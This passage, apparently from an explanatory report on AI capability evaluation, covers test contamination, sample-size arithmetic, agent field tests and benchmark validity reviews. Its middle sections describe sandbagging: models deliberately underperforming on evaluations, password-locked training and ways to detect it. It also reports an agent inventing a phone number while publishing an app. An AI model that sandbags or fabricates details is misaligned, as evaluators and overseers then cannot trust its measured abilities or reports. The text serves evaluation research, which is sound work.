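The same thing could be happening in the worked example. With the original wording, the model scores 20 points higher on the old items than on the new ones, and the method attributes 8 of those points to familiarity. The other 12 points remain after both sets are altered, when the model scores 70% on the old items and 58% on the new ones. Either the model still benefits from having memorised the old items, or the new items were harder to begin with. Researchers can tell these apart only if they have matched the new items to the old ones in difficulty, as GSM1k did.

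Xiao and Cheng also found that newly generated questions can reveal contamination that paraphrases miss. Models trained on paraphrased test questions looked uncontaminated when the researchers compared their scores on the originals and the paraphrases, but they scored about 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly generated questions of the same kind.

Evaluators sometimes drop test items they suspect are contaminated, as Anthropic did with SWE-bench. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reports simulations in which this failed when the contaminated items were the hard ones. Suppose that, without recall, a model would solve 80% of 70 clean items and 40% of 30 contaminated ones. Its true score is 68%, but it would score 80% if the contaminated items were dropped.

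These corrections matter little for some purposes. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the 47 public models (rank correlation 0.997). This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, although models may still recall answers to paraphrased questions. It is less reassuring for a developer whose safeguards depend on a fixed threshold, because contamination that raises every score equally can push several models over the threshold without changing their order.

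### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to compare scores on two independent sets of items, accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. They need about

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

items in each set, where p is the typical share of correct answers. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,300. A ten-point difference needs only about 330 items per set, but a two-point difference needs about 8,200. With 500 items in each set, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect is about 8 points.

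A difference in differences combines four scores. If all four came from independent sets, each set would need twice as many items. Researchers can save most of this cost by giving the model the same items in both versions, because only items whose result changes then add noise. If q is the share of items that change in either direction, one such comparison needs about

n ≈ q(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

items. With q = 0.15 and d = 0.05, that is about 470.

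Opoku and Banahene found no sign of contamination when they audited five open models on 200 GSM8K questions and 200 school science questions. But their rule for claiming contamination would have caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so this result is weak evidence that the models were uncontaminated.

### Testing whole tasks and real outcomes

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose testing agents on a few long tasks in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, and researchers then read the logs closely.

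In the first test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where to find some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the review form. A benchmark that only ran the app's code would not have revealed this.

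This one success shows that an agent can publish an app, but not how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank models. An agent with internet access may also find a solution to the task online, so an end-to-end test still needs the check for lookup.

Even a complete task is still a test, and its result may differ from what happens when people use the model. The laboratory trial compared virology scores with what novices could actually do. For harmful requests, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a cheaper calculation that uses records of real conversations:

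calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests about violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These rates are similar, but violent or extremist requests make up 0.79% of real requests and sexual ones 5.93%. By the formula, the model would comply with violent or extremist requests in about 0.15% of all queries and with sexual ones in about 0.90%, roughly six times as often. The paper prints 1.15% and 0.12%, which don't follow from its inputs, and the two rows may have been swapped. Either way, the calculation estimates how often the model complies, not how often someone comes to harm.

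### Why failures prove less than successes

One verified success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, provided the evaluator has ruled out any recall or lookup that the capability claim excludes. A failure is harder to interpret. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural testing gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but gives an upper bound only if the model cooperates.

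An evaluator who wants to claim that a model cannot do something needs many attempts. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. A hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and 300 failures with a rate of up to 1%. For small n the approximation is a little too high: for ten failures, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

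This bound is less reassuring when an attacker can also make many attempts. If the true success rate is at the bound, another n attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The bound also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.4% on problems of that kind. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3%, so this result alone doesn't show that Sol is worse.

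Repeating a test helps only if the attempts give the model a fair chance. A hundred runs with an unsuitable prompt are mainly evidence about the prompt, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The evaluator therefore has to try different prompts, tools and budgets. For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator also has to try further training, since an attacker with the weights could do the same.

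Developers do not always show that they have tried hard enough to find out what their models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework in which a developer promises to use prompting, further training and tools to avoid underestimating its models. The paper gives the framework 50% on this criterion because the developer does not show that its efforts would match a likely attacker's.

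A model may also sandbag, meaning that it has an ability but strategically shows less of it during the evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. To study sandbagging, researchers can train a model to use a skill only when the prompt contains a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors could train models to defeat dangerous-capability tests.

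On multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can look for scores below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from tests for feigned memory loss and other feigned impairments. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as guessing, so someone who scores well below that must know enough to avoid the right answers. On 100 questions with four options, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests.

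However, a model can underperform without scoring below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly, chose option E or F 58% of the time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that picks by position scores at about chance and appears not to know the answers. The uneven choice of options would reveal this strategy, but a more capable model could vary its wrong answers. Evidence that a model lacks a skill is therefore stronger when it doesn't depend entirely on the model's answers, for instance when further training on the task also fails to produce the skill.

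### When discounting recall hides a danger

An evaluator who assumes too much recall can dismiss a real capability. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer must add safeguards if its true ability exceeds 65%. If the evaluator assumes that recall could supply half the answers (e·r = 0.5), the inflation formula gives a true ability of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 60%, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards. If recall could in fact supply only a tenth of the answers, the true ability is 78%, which is above the threshold.

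Evidence of recall or lookup can be so striking that it is easy to discount every success where it appears, including those the model could have achieved unaided. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, subtracting every success in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix would have left it with less than half the score it achieved without lookup.

Recall can itself be dangerous. If a model reproduces a working exploit from its training data, an attacker can use it on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix, just as if the model had worked it out. Remembering that the answer to question 12 is C doesn't help an attacker. Before discounting a score, an evaluator needs to know whether the model recalled an answer key or usable knowledge, and whether an attacker could have found that knowledge as easily without the model.

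### What two reviews of benchmarks found

Benchmark builders could do much of this checking before they publish. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined how often they do. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 for mentions of benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts then selected and coded 445 papers.

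Of these, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because most papers had a single main reviewer and agreement on the 46 reviewed twice was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

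Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders:

- Define the ability.
- Keep other abilities, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back.
- Use statistics to compare models.
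- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

They apply the checklist to GSM8K and judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but less so for claims about logical reasoning. They would have added held-out questions, an analysis of errors and a canary string, which is a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove a test from their training data. The checklist has no item on preventing models from looking up answers during the test, which matters much more for agents than for the question-and-answer tests that were common in the period reviewed. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues call contamination "basically inevitable" because training datasets are too large to clean thoroughly.

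Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety, including tests of bias, harmful content and resistance to misuse. They recorded which risks each benchmark covered, how it expressed risk, and how it linked its score to the real world. They found that 81% tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and 89% used fixed data. A pass/fail rate counts a rude reply and usable weapons advice as equal failures. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity.

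Fixed data makes it easier to compare models, but the test items can leak. Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, including that benchmark builders state which risks a test leaves out, record the exact versions of the model and grader, and add a safety margin when they use a score to judge risk in practice. They describe their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

The paper's demonstration, a small benchmark on conversations with teenagers about mental health, shows how much work grading can take. Its automatic grader agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

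### Separating size, error and capability

Statistics can also help separate an ability from the quirks of a single test. If several tests depend on the same ability, a model that has it should do well on all of them, while an advantage on only one test suggests another cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, developed this idea into a formal model. In simplified form, it has two parts:

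capability = w·log(model size) + residual

score = L·capability + error

Here w describes how strongly a capability grows with the number of parameters, and L describes how much a test depends on each capability. The error term accounts for quirks of individual tests, such as an unusual answer format. Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

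Kearns compared this approach with two others. Ordinary factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test results, ignores model size. It produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and seemed to be partly a stand-in for size. Kearns's approach instead produced two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%, and a smaller one. It also did better on measures that weigh fit against complexity. But a version that left out size and only allowed for the curved relationship between ability and score produced nearly the same factors. Allowing for the curve, rather than including size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

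The other approach, based on scaling laws, estimates capabilities from benchmark scores alone, without using model size, and does not separately account for measurement error. Kearns's model had a lower average error when predicting results on unseen sets of tasks (1.156 versus 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set of tasks.

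The method can miss contamination, an important limitation, because all 19 sets come from the same benchmark. A model that had trained on all of BIG-Bench Hard would do better on every set, and this could be misread as capability. The method would be more useful with benchmarks from different sources that are unlikely to have leaked together.

### Can validation keep up with new models?

The main practical objection to these checks is that they take longer than the time between model releases. For example, developers released new frontier models while the laboratory trial was still running.

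Published research on AI has a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. Among the 12,668 whose models could be placed on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. That lag is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

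Slow research may explain only part of this gap, because some researchers tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because most papers did not give test dates and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

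Evaluators don't have to repeat every step for every model. They can audit a benchmark's grading once and reuse the result until the benchmark changes. Blocking lookup and running altered items are largely automatic once the tools are built. Comparing scores with real outcomes is the slow step, and METR's post suggests doing it only periodically. Meanwhile, a developer can apply safeguards as a precaution and relax them if the results justify it.

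Better reporting would also make old results more useful. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among the full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Their proposed 13-item reporting checklist covers details like these, so that a reader in 2027 can tell what a 2025 result applies to.

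Evidence that a model can do something stays useful longer than evidence that it cannot. If a model from 2025 could complete a dangerous task, its successors probably can too, unless their developers removed the skill. A failure by the 2025 model is weak evidence about its successors, and even the same model may succeed with a better harness.

Calibration can also go out of date. Suppose a trial finds that a model scoring 50% on a virology test gives novices little help. A later model with the same score might help more because it explains procedures better, or less because its developer tuned it to the test. Evaluators who rely on an old trial therefore need to check whether new models resemble those it tested, for example by comparing the advice old and new models give on the steps where novices got stuck.
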